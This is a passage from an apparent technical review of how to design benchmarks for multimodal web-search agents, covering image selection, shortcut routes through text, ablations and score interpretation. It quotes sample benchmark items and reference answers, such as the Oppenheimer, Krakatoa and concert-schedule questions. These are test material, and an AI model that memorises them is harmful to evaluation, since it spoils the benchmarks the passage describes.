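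The definition is part of the problem, because "enough use of the picture" has no fixed meaning. A judge may well clear an agent that takes the main shortcut, searching with the whole picture and reading the titles, because it has made an image-related tool call. Adding reverse image search cut GPT-4o's modality-shortcut rate by 23.2 points, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o examined the picture more carefully, since its phantom-grounding rate rose by 18.9 points at the same time. In contrast, Wu, Gao and Yang do count it as a shortcut when Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on its own visual recognition and misidentifies the picture, even though that agent did use the picture.

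They also reran 208 correct runs with a blank white picture, and 206 no longer produced a correct answer. In the other two, the question's wording was enough. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain so large a loss, so agents need the picture to start on MMSearch-Plus questions. The test can't show that the agents reasoned about the picture, because a blank picture also makes reverse image search useless.

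A builder who uses a judge model on logs will probably get better results from narrow questions than from a broad label. For example, "Did the agent name the subject before the name appeared in any search result?" and "Did the agent open a picture from the source page?" can both be answered from the log. Two people should first answer the questions on a few dozen logs. The builder should then use the judge only for questions on which it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.

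## Choosing images that one search cannot identify

The fixed workflow starts with a whole-image search that returns a name. A benchmark builder can block it at this step by choosing images for which the search returns nothing useful. Tao and colleagues built MMSearch-Plus this way, and Zeng and colleagues did the same with VDR-Bench. Their results suggest that careful image selection works well against a single search but less well against an agent that runs several.

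### Kinds of picture and their costs

| Choice | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame from inside a video | A match with an indexed copy | Recognising the scene, or reading its lettering and searching for the words | The evidence for the answer may exist only in the video |
| Scene with several people or things | Page titles that name the one the question is about | Searching with a crop of each | The question must single out one of them without giving it away |
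| Blurred or masked region | Recognising a face or reading a sign | A match based on the rest of the picture | The picture may no longer determine the answer |

Search engines index few of the frames inside a video. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated videos, tested this by sending 16 evenly spaced frames from each of 222 edited videos to Google Lens and keeping the top ten results per frame. For 26% of the videos, at least one result was the original source. The success rate for a single random frame therefore lies between 1.6% (if only one frame worked for each of those videos) and 26% (if all 16 did). The searches succeeded when a frame matched a thumbnail, a cover image or another picture on the web, so a benchmark builder should avoid such frames.

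These figures support using video frames, but each frame still needs checking. The editing may have made some frames harder to match. The test also counted a search as successful only if it found the original video, whereas an agent taking a shortcut needs only a page that names the event.

Even if a frame is not indexed, a model that recognizes what it shows can search for the source with text. In the same study, models looked at the frames, wrote text queries based on the people, events and places they recognized, and examined at most six videos. GPT-5.5 found the source of 60% of the videos this way, and Qwen3-VL-235B found 23%. This requires some visual ability, but not much if the frame contains a famous face or a large caption.

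Video frames also have a drawback. Zhang and colleagues object that the core evidence for MMSearch-Plus questions is often in videos or special files that an agent's tools can't open. A builder who takes a picture from a video should therefore check that a page or image the agent can open also supports the answer.

The builder can instead use photographs that few people have shared. *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024) reports that Google's reverse image search works best on widely published content and less well on pictures that users post on social media. The builder can also take new photographs, as long as public facts exist about what they show.

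A search engine may well find a picture of a scene with several things in it, but the page title will probably describe the whole scene. If the question is about one of twelve shop signs in a street, the name of the street doesn't answer it. Such questions are hard to word, because the writer has to indicate the sign without revealing which shop it belongs to.

Blurring and masking mainly stop a model from recognising or reading something in a picture. Tao and colleagues masked faces and licence plates for privacy, and blurred or masked critical regions of some pictures that models had found too easy. Such edits may do little against reverse image search, because the engine compares features of the whole picture, most of which remain. If the search finds the original, the agent can see what the builder hid. Masking can also remove the only detail that separates the right answer from the alternatives,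 so someone should solve each question from the masked picture before adding it to the benchmark.

### Checking a picture in live search

The builder can find out whether a picture is identifiable by searching for it:

1. Take the exact file that the agent will receive, after any resizing or masking, and submit it to the search service that the agent will use.
2. Save the date and every title, snippet, link and AI-written summary that comes back.
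3. Reject the picture if any of this text names the subject or the event, even if the matching picture is a different photograph of it.
4. Repeat the search on the other main engines.
5. Repeat it with a fixed set of crops, and record those results separately.

Google Lens is the first engine to test, because many agents use it. *MTA-Agent* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes its reverse image search as based on Google Lens. Tao and colleagues get their search results through SerpApi, and Wu and colleagues use SerpApi for reverse image search. The builder should then test Bing, Yandex and TinEye, which the fact-checking site Snopes lists alongside Google Images, because someone who runs the benchmark later may connect an agent to any of them.

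A simple set of crops is the whole picture, its four quarters and its nine ninths. That makes 14 searches per picture, or 4,200 per engine for a benchmark of 300 pictures. A name that turns up only for a crop needn't disqualify the picture, since the builder may want to test whether agents crop well. But a program with no visual judgement could have found the same name by trying every crop.

A picture that one search cannot identify today may be identifiable in six months if somebody posts the same frame with a caption or a news site uses it as a thumbnail. Publishing the benchmark can have the same effect. Tao and colleagues, for instance, print one of their pictures in the paper with its question and an outline of the solution.

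Search engines also change, so a street scene that one search could not identify when the engine matched only the whole picture may become identifiable. Google's *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually* (2025) describes a "visual search fan-out", which recognises secondary objects in a picture as well as the main subject and runs several queries in the background. Google's *Ask a Techspert* gives the example of a photographed outfit, for which the system retrieves results for the hat, shoes and jacket at once. Google describes the feature as part of AI Mode, its conversational search product, so an agent that receives ordinary Lens results may not benefit from it yet.

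The builder should therefore publish the date of the check and repeat it, at least on a sample. If none of n randomly chosen pictures has become identifiable since the first check, the 95% upper limit on the share of all pictures that have become identifiable is about 3/n. For example, if none of 60 sampled pictures has become identifiable, the share is probably below 5%.

### How Tao and colleagues built MMSearch-Plus

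The 311 tasks in MMSearch-Plus combine hard-to-find pictures with questions about things the pictures don't show. Tao and colleagues made them in five steps:

1. They chose eight categories, such as sports, music and academic research, and wrote search keywords for each, partly with a language model.
2. They used the keywords to find videos on video-sharing platforms and research papers on arXiv. They treated each video or paper as an "event", meaning something that happened or appeared at a particular time and that other sources may describe.
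3. Annotators picked frames from the videos and took screenshots of figures and tables in the papers. A suitable screenshot contained vague or noisy information, showed something unfamiliar, and was not directly findable with Google image search.
4. Annotators wrote questions that require the solver to work out which event the picture comes from and then look beyond it.
5. They tested the questions on leading models and changed or dropped those that a model could answer without searching.

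Tao and colleagues call the fourth step "spatial-temporal extrapolation". Spatial questions are about something outside the frame or hidden within it, such as a person who is off-screen or facing away. Temporal questions are about what came before or after, such as the next goal in a match. One task pairs a video game scene with the question "What is the name of the previous level?", and the answer is "Exercise Hall".

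This disrupts another step in the fixed workflow. The text next to a matching picture usually describes what the picture shows, so it is less likely to contain a fact about the previous level or the next goal. Even if a search finds the frame, the agent still has to find that fact, though it may need only text to do so.

The questions are also short, averaging 12.5 words, which leaves little room for clues in the wording. There are 279 different questions and 306 different answers, so some tasks share the same question. When two tasks have the same question but different answers, the solver needs the picture to determine which answer is right.

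### From a concert photograph to a performance time

The MMSearch-Plus item that asks for a singer's performance time at a 2025 concert shows how a solver gets from scattered clues to a fact outside the picture. The question contains no name, place or date, so it is useless as a search query, and the time isn't written anywhere in the photograph. Tao and colleagues intend the solution to go as follows:

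1. The agent examines the photograph in detail and finds song lyrics in tiny lettering, festival and brand signs, an unusual stage prop and the singer.
2. It searches with the lyrics and a crop of the singer to identify the artist.
3. It uses the other clues to identify the festival, including the city and date.
4. It finds the festival's official schedule, checks that it fits the other evidence, and reads off the artist's time.

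The artist and the festival together usually identify a single performance, but neither clue is enough alone. An artist on tour may have performed in dozens of places in 2025, and a festival may have dozens of acts. If a whole-image search returns only the artist's name, the agent could still choose the wrong concert.

The item has two weaknesses besides the text-only route through the lyrics and the festival's name. The answer depends on a schedule that the organisers may take down after the festival. The schedule also gives the planned time, which may differ from when the singer came on stage.

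### What the MMSearch-Plus scores show

Tao and colleagues tested o3 with different tools. They also gave people a Chrome browser and between 10 and 20 minutes per task.

| Available to the solver | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| o3: picture, no search | 15.1% | 47 |
| o3: picture and whole-image search results | 19.3% | 60 |
| o3: picture and text search | 37.0% | 115 |
| o3: picture, text search and image search | 36.0% | 112 |
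| o3: the same, with marked regions to zoom into and search | 37.6% | 117 |
| People with a browser | 22.8% | 71 |

With whole-image search, o3 solved only 13 more tasks, which suggests that choosing obscure pictures largely worked. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B provides a more sensitive test because it solved no tasks without search. With the whole-image results, it solved 42 (13.5%), so the results of a single search were enough for about one task in seven, despite the effort to avoid findable pictures. Gemini's summaries of the results may account for some of these successes.

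Text search alone did as well as the full set of tools. o3 could see the picture in both conditions, so this result shows only that searching with the picture added nothing to the total. That is roughly what should happen if the builders succeeded in choosing pictures that search engines can't find. In the blank-picture test by Wu, Gao and Yang, nearly all the correct answers disappeared, which leaves little doubt that agents need these pictures to get started.

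The marked regions are boxes that annotators drew around the key things in each picture. Tao and colleagues added them because models were bad at choosing precise crops. The boxes raised o3's score by 1.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9 and Qwen's by 1.0. Gains this small could be partly chance. The boxes also weaken the test of vision because they show the agent where to look. A builder testing whether agents can find the important detail themselves should report scores without the boxes.

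### How Zeng and colleagues built VDR-Bench

VDR-Bench has 2,000 questions. Zeng and colleagues started from pictures that contain several things and made sure that each question depends on a part of the picture:

1. *Filter.* They collected pictures from existing datasets and removed those with low resolution. Qwen3-VL-235B then selected realistic scenes with several people or things in them.
2. *Crop and search.* Annotators cut out regions such as a logo, a landmark or a person, and ran an image search on each crop.
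3. *Verify the entity.* They extracted candidate names from the titles and captions of the results. Qwen3-VL-235B checked that the results matched the crop, and people checked that a whole-image search wouldn't easily give the same name.
4. *Write a seed question.* Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simple question that requires recognising the entity, and people reviewed it.
5. *Extend it.* They linked the entity to a knowledge graph and followed random paths to related facts, such as a company's founder or home city. The longer question asks for a fact at the end of the path.
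6. *Check solvability.* A program checked that the recorded crops, names and graph links lead to the answer. People then removed questions with shortcuts or more than one reasonable answer.

The third step is the most important for image selection. It requires that a live search find each entity's name from a crop of the picture but not from the whole picture.

| Tools | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
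|---|---|---|
| No search | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Whole-image search | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| Text search | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Whole-image and text search | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Cropped and text search | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| The same, with prompts to crop repeatedly | 30.0% | 21.2% |

Whole-image and text search raised Gemini's score by 2.4 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 500 questions, so this gain is about 12 questions and could be due to chance. On MMSearch, the same two tools raised Gemini's score by 29.8 points.

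Qwen scored 6.0% with whole-image search and 17.2% with cropped search on the same questions, so their general difficulty can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that selecting images this way blocks the original shortcut.

The last row uses Zeng and colleagues' Multi-turn Visual Forcing, which prompts the model to search the picture at several scales and then reason further from what it finds. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet each gained 7.4 points from this and Qwen3-VL-235B gained 6.2, so the benefit isn't specific to Gemini. On another test set, the share of Gemini's runs that found the required entities rose from 13.0% to 32.0%, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from identifying them.

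### Hard questions or faulty ones?

A low score does not prove that a benchmark tests vision. Agents would also fail questions that have a wrong reference answer, depend on a page that has disappeared, or are ambiguous, and these failures would make the benchmark look difficult.

The early results couldn't rule this out. People solved only 22.8% of MMSearch-Plus, and 34% of the tasks that Tao and colleagues labeled easy because models could answer them with little or no searching. They may have needed more than twenty minutes. For VDR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues report no human score, and their program checked the questions against recorded evidence, which an agent searching the live web may not find.

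Later scores partly answer the question. *VGR-Searcher* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models with a full set of search and image tools. Each cell below gives the score without tools, then with them.

| Model | MMSearch-Plus | VDR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 26.7%, 72.3% | 19.2%, 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9.3%, 69.8% | 10.4%, 47.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.6%, 66.2% | 19.6%, 43.4% |

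If an agent reaches the reference answer, the question is very probably answerable. Based on Kimi's scores, at most about 28% of MMSearch-Plus questions and about half of VDR-Bench questions could be unanswerable. The true shares are probably much lower, because different models fail on different questions. A builder can narrow the range by pooling all the runs and checking by hand the questions that no model has solved.

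Guo, Zhu and colleagues found that DeepSeek averaged 70.6 tool calls per task on MMSearch-Plus, including 30.3 text searches, 9.8 zooms and only 2.3 reverse image searches. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the benchmark can now be solved with one search. DeepSeek seems to have worked mostly by looking closely at images and searching with text, although the counts don't show which calls mattered.

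### Repeated cropping as the next fixed workflow

VDR-Bench blocks whole-image search, but an agent can still crop each prominent object, search with every crop, read the titles of the results, and continue in text. This repeats what the annotators did in the second and third steps of the pipeline. The builders kept only entities that a cropped search could identify, so this routine should work on most questions as long as the search results stay the same.

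Developers are already turning this routine into a standard tool. *Video-DeepResearch* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions about videos, instructs its agent to pick the most informative frames and draw a box around "the single most discriminative region" in each, such as a logo, jersey or face. The tool then runs a reverse image search on all the crops in parallel. In *SimpleSearch-VL*, one call can search one whole picture and a region of another. If search engines look up secondary objects themselves, as Google describes, the agent may not need to crop.

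The routine requires more vision than a whole-image search. The agent has to find what the question refers to and draw a sensible box around it. *SimpleSearch-VL* also tells its agent to compare each result's thumbnail with the region it searched for before trusting the title. These skills amount to locating and matching things, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that the agent can reason about how the details of a picture relate to each other.

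A benchmark builder can measure how much the answers depend on what the agent sees in its crops by making the cropping tool return only black patches. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark about finding details in crowded scenes, includes this control. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.0% with real crops and 12.0% with black ones. On V\*, an older benchmark, every model scored at least 75.9% with black crops, so its questions hardly depend on what the crops show.

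In a browsing benchmark, an agent both looks at a crop and searches with it, so this control should show the model a black patch but still send the real crop to the search engine. If the score barely drops, the agent was mainly using crops to obtain names. The opposite version, in which the model sees the crop but can't search with it, measures how much the agent can do by looking.

The routine is harder if the builder chooses pictures in which no single region identifies the event. Suppose the picture has k useful regions, and let Rᵢ be the set of events that fit region i. The builder wants every Rᵢ to contain several events and R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₖ to contain exactly one. The concert photograph comes close to this. But if each region yields a name, the agent can combine the names in text. Details without names, such as a small variation in a uniform, are better because the agent has to compare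 them with other pictures.

### After the agent has the name

Once the agent has the name, the rest of a VDR-Bench question is text search, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Leaving aside guesses and remembered answers,

accuracy = P(name found) × P(answer correct | name found)

An agent that scores 30% may have identified the subject in 30% of the questions and answered all of those correctly, or it may have identified the subject in 60% and failed half of those because the text search was too hard. The score alone doesn't show whether the agent needs better vision or better searching.

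To measure how much of the difficulty comes from identifying the subject, the builder can remove the picture, add the verified name to the question and leave text search available. If the score is then close to 100%, nearly all the difficulty was in identifying the subject. If it is 50%, the agent fails half the time on the text part alone. Zeng and colleagues recorded the names while building the questions, so this control would take little work to run on VDR-Bench, but they don't report one.

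A builder could also publish the seed questions, which ask about the same entities as the full questions but without the extra links, and report scores on both. The score on the seed questions would mostly reflect whether the agent can find and identify things in a picture, and the drop on the full questions would show how much harder the added text search makes the task.

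## Requiring new visual evidence during the search

Even when no single search can identify the picture in a question, an agent that does identify it can often answer the rest using text alone. Benchmark builders can prevent this by making a later step depend on another picture, which the agent has to find on the web and look at.

### The formal test

*DeepVoyager-VL* sets two conditions. One is about what the agent does with a picture. Let oₜ be a new visual observation at turn t, and let aᵤ be the agent's action at turn u. Then, for some t < u,

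oₜ settles something that aᵤ needs.

For example, the agent might find a photograph of a statue, read the name on its base and then search for that name. Reading the final answer off a photograph doesn't count, because no later action depends on it.

The other condition, given earlier, concerns the possible answers to a question q with starting images S, found images R and other evidence K. Exactly one answer must fit all the evidence, Y(q, S, R, K) = {y}, and more than one must fit when the found images are removed, |Y(q, S, ∅, K)| > 1.

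Different images can satisfy these two conditions. Suppose the statue's name also appears in the caption, and the agent later reads the final answer off an unrelated photograph. The statue meets the condition about actions, although the caption would have sufficed, and the unrelated photograph meets the condition about answers. A stricter test would require a single image r that settles something a later action needs and for which |Y(q, S, R without r, K)| is greater than 1.

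The construction rules in *DeepVoyager-VL* come close to this stricter test. Its pipeline lays out a chain of steps g₁, …, gₙ before putting the question into words, with the output of each step serving as the input to the next. Let U(L) be the set of candidates that fit all the clues in L. The main rules are:

- For some j < n, the output of gⱼ is a fact visible in a found image.
- |U(L)| = 1, and |U(L without ℓ)| > 1 for every main clue ℓ.
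- The text that helps an agent find an image doesn't contain the answer or another name for it.
- The thing that the chain leads to doesn't appear in the starting images.

The rule about dropping clues guards against wording that gives too much away, as the lake in Princeton does in the *Iron Man* item.

The rule about helpful text is too narrow because it covers only the final answer. A page title could still name a person the agent was supposed to recognise partway through the search. Builders should apply the same rule to every fact the agent is meant to read from an image.

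*DeepVoyager-VL* uses its roughly 7,000 questions for training, not as a benchmark. On a sample of them, image tools made up 64.3% of an agent's calls, compared with 10.1% to 40.6% on three other training sets. The agent used images more often on these questions, but that doesn't show it needed them. The pipeline removes images to check that each question depends on them, but the paper doesn't report how many questions failed this check.

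### How five benchmarks try to block text

| Benchmark | Questions | Rule against text routes | Ablation that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BrowseComp | 224 | Some of the evidence is in images or videos | All tools removed |
| BrowseComp-V³ | 300 | Evidence is spread across text and pictures | Agent can't open found images |
| VisBrowse-Bench | 169 | At least three hops and two pieces of visual evidence | Image tools removed |
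| InterLV-Search | 2,061 | Found images must guide later searches | Image search removed |
| VisSearch-Bench | 204 | Nothing else can replace the critical visual evidence | Image tools removed |

A hop is a step from one fact to the next, such as from an actor to a film.

Wu and colleagues report that 57% of the questions in MM-BrowseComp come with a picture. The rest are text only, so any visual evidence has to come from the search.

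The questions in *BrowseComp-V³* have three levels of visual difficulty. In the 89 questions at the lowest level, the solver matches text to one region of a picture. The 140 questions at the middle level require the solver to combine several regions, and the 71 at the highest level require comparing different images.

For VisBrowse-Bench, experts started from a person or thing, found a related event, and then looked for a picture that led to someone or something else. Two experts reviewed each question to confirm that captions couldn't replace the pictures, and two experts solved each question independently.

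*InterLV-Search* (Hou, Gu et al., 2026) divides its questions into three levels. Level 1 has 975 questions that describe something in words and ask about a detail in its picture. Level 2 has 225 questions that require at least two rounds of finding visual evidence. Both of these levels use a fixed offline collection of 14,943 items. Level 3 has 861 questions that use the live web, and 340 of them require the agent to compare several lines of search before continuing with one.

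VisSearch-Bench has five types of task. The agent may have to check a picture of every item in a set, follow a chain of visual clues, combine the two, distinguish lookalikes, or use the arrangement of things in a picture to decide what to look up. Programs check for shorter routes to the answer, and people review every remaining task.

Hou and colleagues object that VisBrowse-Bench and BrowseComp-V³ mostly use images found during the search as endpoints. They inspected every question in both and concluded that at least 90% of each set doesn't require two or more retrieval steps over visual evidence. This could be consistent with VisBrowse-Bench's rule about two pieces of visual evidence if the starting picture counts as one of them. The agent would then need to find only one more, and could use it just to read off the answer.

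### How much text tools can still do

The most useful comparison has three scores: no tools, text tools only, and all tools. The share of the improvement that depends on image tools is

(all tools − text tools) / (all tools − no tools).

| Benchmark and model | No tools | Without image tools | All tools | Share that depends on image tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisBrowse-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.2 | 42.6 | 47.6 | 25% |
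| VisBrowse-Bench, Kimi K2.5 | 21.3 | 21.9 | 41.4 | 97% |
| InterLV-Search Level 2, GPT-5.4 | 27.4 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 87% |
| InterLV-Search Level 3, GPT-5.4 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 44.3 | 34% |
| VisSearch-Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.0 | 12.3 | 22.5 | 50% |

The starting pictures stay in view throughout, so these shares don't show how much a model depends on vision overall.

#### VisBrowse-Bench

Results for the two models tested on VisBrowse-Bench conflict on how much the benchmark depends on image tools. Opus gained 15.4 points from text search and only 5.0 more when image tools were added, a difference of about eight questions that could be chance. Kimi gained almost nothing from text search but solved 33 more questions when image tools were added, too many to attribute to chance.

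Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models in all three conditions, and image tools added an average of 4.4 points. Kimi was an outlier, and without it the average gain was just under 3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 23.7% to 18.3% with image tools.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Kimi's gain to its frequent use of image search, but their counts don't support this well. Kimi ran about 1.6 image searches per question, fewer than Opus (about 2.2) or Qwen3-VL-235B (about 2.3), and Qwen gained only 3.0 points from image tools. Kimi may have chosen better searches or made better use of the results, or it may have done unusually badly with text tools alone.

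Even a large gain from image tools wouldn't prove that a question requires a picture found during the search, because those tools include cropping and reverse image search, which also help an agent identify the starting picture.

#### InterLV-Search

InterLV-Search shows that the effect of removing image search depends on the search environment. In the offline collection, removing it brought GPT-5.4 almost back to its score without tools. On the live web without image search, GPT-5.4 kept about two-thirds of its improvement from tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept about four-fifths.

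Hou and colleagues suggest that text on the web can partly substitute for visual evidence. This is plausible, since the web has articles, captions and plot summaries, while the offline collection has only short descriptions of each item. But their agent can take screenshots of web pages, so it could still have seen some pictures without image search if it kept that tool.

Models can also guess answers to offline questions. At Level 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 59.5% of questions correctly when the target was among the top five results of its last retrieval, and 34.4% when it wasn't. About four in ten of its correct answers came without the target in those results. It may have seen the target earlier in the search, but many answers are colours, counts or materials, which a model can often guess.

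One Level 3 question shows how a long visual search can end with something a model could easily guess. The question describes three film posters, one of them with "an orange-black volcanic title slab". The agent has to identify the films, compare their running times and pick the middle one, *Krakatoa*, then name the natural event that rises behind the title on its poster. Hou and colleagues argue that this requires looking at the poster. But the answer is a volcanic eruption, which a model could guess from the film's title or even from the word "volcanic" in the question.

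#### BrowseComp-V³ and MM-BrowseComp

*BrowseComp-V³* reports scores with all tools and with none, so its results can't separate the benefit of finding images from that of finding text. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 6.0% without tools and 36.0% with them. An ablation in *DeepVoyager-VL* comes closer to separating the two. Its agent, running on Qwen3.6-35B, scored 39.3% on the *BrowseComp-V³* questions with all tools, 32.7% without image search, and 33.3% when it couldn't open the images it found.

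These drops of about 20 questions suggest that images found during the search help the agent. However, removing the agent's summaries of search results and web pages lowered the score just as much, to 32.3%. The agent that couldn't open images still received captions from a helper model that had seen them, so this ablation partly measures whether a caption is an adequate substitute for the image.

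For MM-BrowseComp, *DeepVoyager-VL* reports scores only with all tools and with none. GPT-5.5's score rose from 17.5% without tools to 51.9% with them. This shows that searching helps answer the questions, but not that they require new visual evidence.

### The *Oppenheimer* log, read to the end

In the *Iron Man* item, Opus named both actors in the lakeside scene, Cillian Murphy and Tom Conti, from memory. At step 4, a search result confirmed that Conti played Einstein but didn't show who wore black. At steps 5 to 7, the agent searched for images of the scene and asked the page reader to look for the clothing in an *Esquire* article. Zhang and colleagues leave out steps 8 to 14. At step 15, the agent compared the two men in an image of the scene. It described Conti in a dark grey or charcoal overcoat, holding a black hat, and Murphy in a brown coat and hat. It correctly answered "Tom Conti".

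The agent used a picture it found to choose between the two actors, but the question is still a weak test of vision. The wording may favor the right guess, because a question about a conversation between the film's hero and "another character" is probably about the other character. The agent described neither coat as clearly black, so the answer depends on which one is darker.

The item also shows the gap in the formal test, since it meets both conditions even though the only found image that mattered came at the end of the search. The agent's crop of the starting poster counts as a new visual observation, and it determines the next search. The image of the lakeside scene, found at the end, rules out one of the two answers.

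In another log from VisBrowse-Bench, a text description was not enough to answer a question that required seeing the image. The question starts with a grey SUV, leads through its maker, Changan, to the singer Jay Chou, and asks for the colour of his tie on a 2025 tour poster. Opus found the poster but sent its link to the page reader, which returned a written description. The description mentioned a blue brocade jacket but didn't mention a tie. Opus guessed blue, but the reference answer is black. This question has more possible answers than the *Oppenheimer* one, though black is an easy guess for a tie.

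### Rewriting the question

A first rewrite can turn the visual detail into a step towards something else:

> The actor shown at the top right of this poster had a role in an acclaimed 2023 film. In one scene, two men talk beside a pond, and one of them is holding his hat. Where was the actor who plays him born?

The picture now determines whose birthplace the agent looks up. One image found during the search meets both conditions, so the question passes the stricter version of the test. It is still a bad question, because without the picture an agent can narrow the answer to Paisley, where Conti was born, or Cork, where Murphy was born, and guess correctly half the time. The agent might also learn about the hat from the published screenplay or a description of the scene.

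Leaving out the pond would add candidates but also make the question ambiguous. *Oppenheimer* is set mostly in a period when many men carried hats, so several scenes might fit. Any picture of only two people has this problem, because wording that identifies the picture nearly gives away the answer.

A group photograph works better, since its description can lead the agent to the picture without saying which person matters:

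> The actor at the top right of this poster appeared in an acclaimed 2023 film. In the photograph at the top of [a named newspaper]'s report on the film's London premiere, one cast member is looking away from the camera. Where was that person born?

The builder has to find a photograph that fits, such as one showing eight cast members, born in eight different places, with exactly one looking away. The newspaper's name matters because another photograph of the same event might show someone else looking away. A caption can list the names from left to right, because the agent still has to see who is looking away, but it can't mention where people are looking.

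The rewrite can be tested on paper by removing one picture at a time and counting the answers that remain:

| Picture removed | Original question | Group-photograph version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Starting picture | 2, because the lake in Princeton identifies the film | Many, because the film could be any acclaimed film of 2023 |
| Found picture | 2 | 8 |

This test covers only the text that the builder knows about, so the builder should also run the question with an agent. Two runs are particularly informative:

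1. Give the agent the film's name, the titles and captions of the photographs, and all the text tools, but hide every returned image. It should do no better than guessing.
2. Give it the right photograph and the text tools. It should nearly always succeed. If it doesn't, the detail may be too faint, or the reference answer may be wrong.

Each run needs several attempts. An agent that picks at random from eight people has a 1.6% chance of being right at least three times out of five. With two people, the chance is 50%. In practice, a model may name the film's star every time, so the correct answer, the person looking away, should be someone else.

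The condition |Y(q, S, ∅, K)| > 1 is therefore too weak for a benchmark. With m equally likely answers, guessing gives a score of 1/m. A builder who wants to keep that score below 10% needs more than ten plausible answers, or two independent visual details with at least four possibilities each.

VisSearch-Bench makes answers harder to guess by asking for sets of items. If the agent has to select the items in a ten-item catalogue that meet a visual condition, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible selections. But one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. An agent that judges each item correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 recovered 44.1% of the intermediate results but got only 8.8% of the final answers right.

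Lookalikes are another good source of plausible wrong answers. Wu and colleagues tested 16 models without tools on 34 tasks of this type, and none answered any correctly. With search tools, the best models solved 44.1%.

### What ModalSearcher's ablations add

An ablation can understate how much a benchmark depends on pictures if the agent is bad at finding them. In *ModalSearcher*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose between text and image searches. They also built ModalSearch-Bench, which has 100 questions that need only the starting visual evidence and 200 that require new visual evidence.

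They then tested the model before and after training without image tools, but with text search and page reading. The table lists the drop in points on VisBrowse-Bench first and ModalSearch-Bench second.

| Tools removed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Image search with a written query | 4.1, 3.5 | 9.2, 8.5 |
| Reverse image search as well | 2.4, 2.8 | 12.1, 12.5 |

Before training, the model searched for images with a written query on only 37.9% of the questions that required new visual evidence, compared with 93.4% after training. Removing a tool that an agent rarely uses can't have much effect, so builders should run this ablation with an agent that uses image search well.

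When the trained agent could no longer search for images with a written query, its score fell by only 1.6 points on MMSearch and 1.0 on BrowseComp-VL. This fits the view that questions on these older benchmarks seldom require new images during the search.

Text still accounts for much of the score on the newer benchmarks. Without either image tool, the trained agent kept 64% of its score on VisBrowse-Bench and 73% on ModalSearch-Bench. It could still download images through its page reader, so not all of the remaining score came from text. But it had learned to search with image tools, and losing them may have disrupted its searches in other ways.

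Yin and colleagues hide the names and visual targets in each question, but acknowledge that this doesn't rule out finding the answer through text.

#### Training on text alone

The same team also trained the model on three sets of 7,000 questions. One set had no pictures, another had them only at the start, and the third could have them at any step.

| Training questions | MMSearch | BrowseComp-VL | VisBrowse-Bench | ModalSearch-Bench |
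|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.6 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Text only | 58.7 | 37.9 | 19.5 | 28.7 |
| Pictures at the start | 63.6 | 39.8 | 21.3 | 33.0 |
| Pictures at any step | 63.0 | 41.9 | 26.6 | 37.3 |

Text-only training produced 45% of the full improvement on VisBrowse-Bench and 64% on ModalSearch-Bench. Much of what the untrained model lacked was therefore general search skill, so a higher score on these benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean better vision, even though they were designed around visual evidence.

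Adding pictures at later steps raised scores by a further 5.3 points on VisBrowse-Bench and 4.3 on ModalSearch-Bench, but made no real difference on MMSearch. This is some of the better evidence that the newer benchmarks test something MMSearch doesn't.

The image-hiding test in *WeAgent-MMSearch* points the same way, since it cost Liu and colleagues' agent far more on VisTarget-Bench than on MMSearch.

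### Costs

Such questions take a lot of expert work to create. More than 20 researchers built the 300 questions in *BrowseComp-V³*, and other people repeated each recorded search to check it. For ModalSearch-Bench, a program generated 900 candidates, and experts checked each one by hand and kept 300.

The resulting benchmarks are small. Opus's score of 47.6% on VisBrowse-Bench has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. For a single VisSearch-Bench task type with 34 tasks, the margin around a score of 44% is about 17 points. These sets can show large differences between agents, but they can't rank agents with similar scores.

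Automation makes larger question sets possible, and InterLV-Search has about seven times as many questions as BrowseComp-V³. But the *Krakatoa* question passed both automated filters and human supervision. Builders who generate questions automatically should at least test each one with the images found during the search hidden, and drop those that an agent still answers reliably.

A question that depends on a picture found during the search can also break if that picture changes. If a newspaper replaced the photograph at the top of its report, the group-photograph question would have a different answer or none. *BrowseComp-V³* reduces this risk by favouring facts that don't change. Yin and colleagues check whether the results of a search for a picture's description all show the same thing. If they don't, the picture can only serve as a starting image, because an agent couldn't be expected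 to find it.

Both Zhang et al. and *BrowseComp-V³* criticise MM-BrowseComp for relying on videos and other files that agents' tools can't open. GPT-5.5's score of 51.9% suggests that at least half of the questions are answerable, but some failures may be due to inaccessible files rather than the agent's ability.

People can't always solve a question even when the evidence for it is public. On BrowseComp-V³, people with PhD-level expertise solved 68.0% of the questions with a browser and up to 30 minutes for each.

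An offline copy of the evidence prevents dead links, but it can make routes to the answer through text look rarer than they are. InterLV-Search's offline questions depended heavily on image search, while its live-web questions depended on it much less. If a builder saves only the pages in the reference solution, the copy will leave out other pages that describe the same picture in words. The copy should therefore also include the pages that agents opened in trial runs on the live web, especially runs that reached the correct answer without the agent seeing the picture.

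## Screening questions for memory and guessing, before and after release

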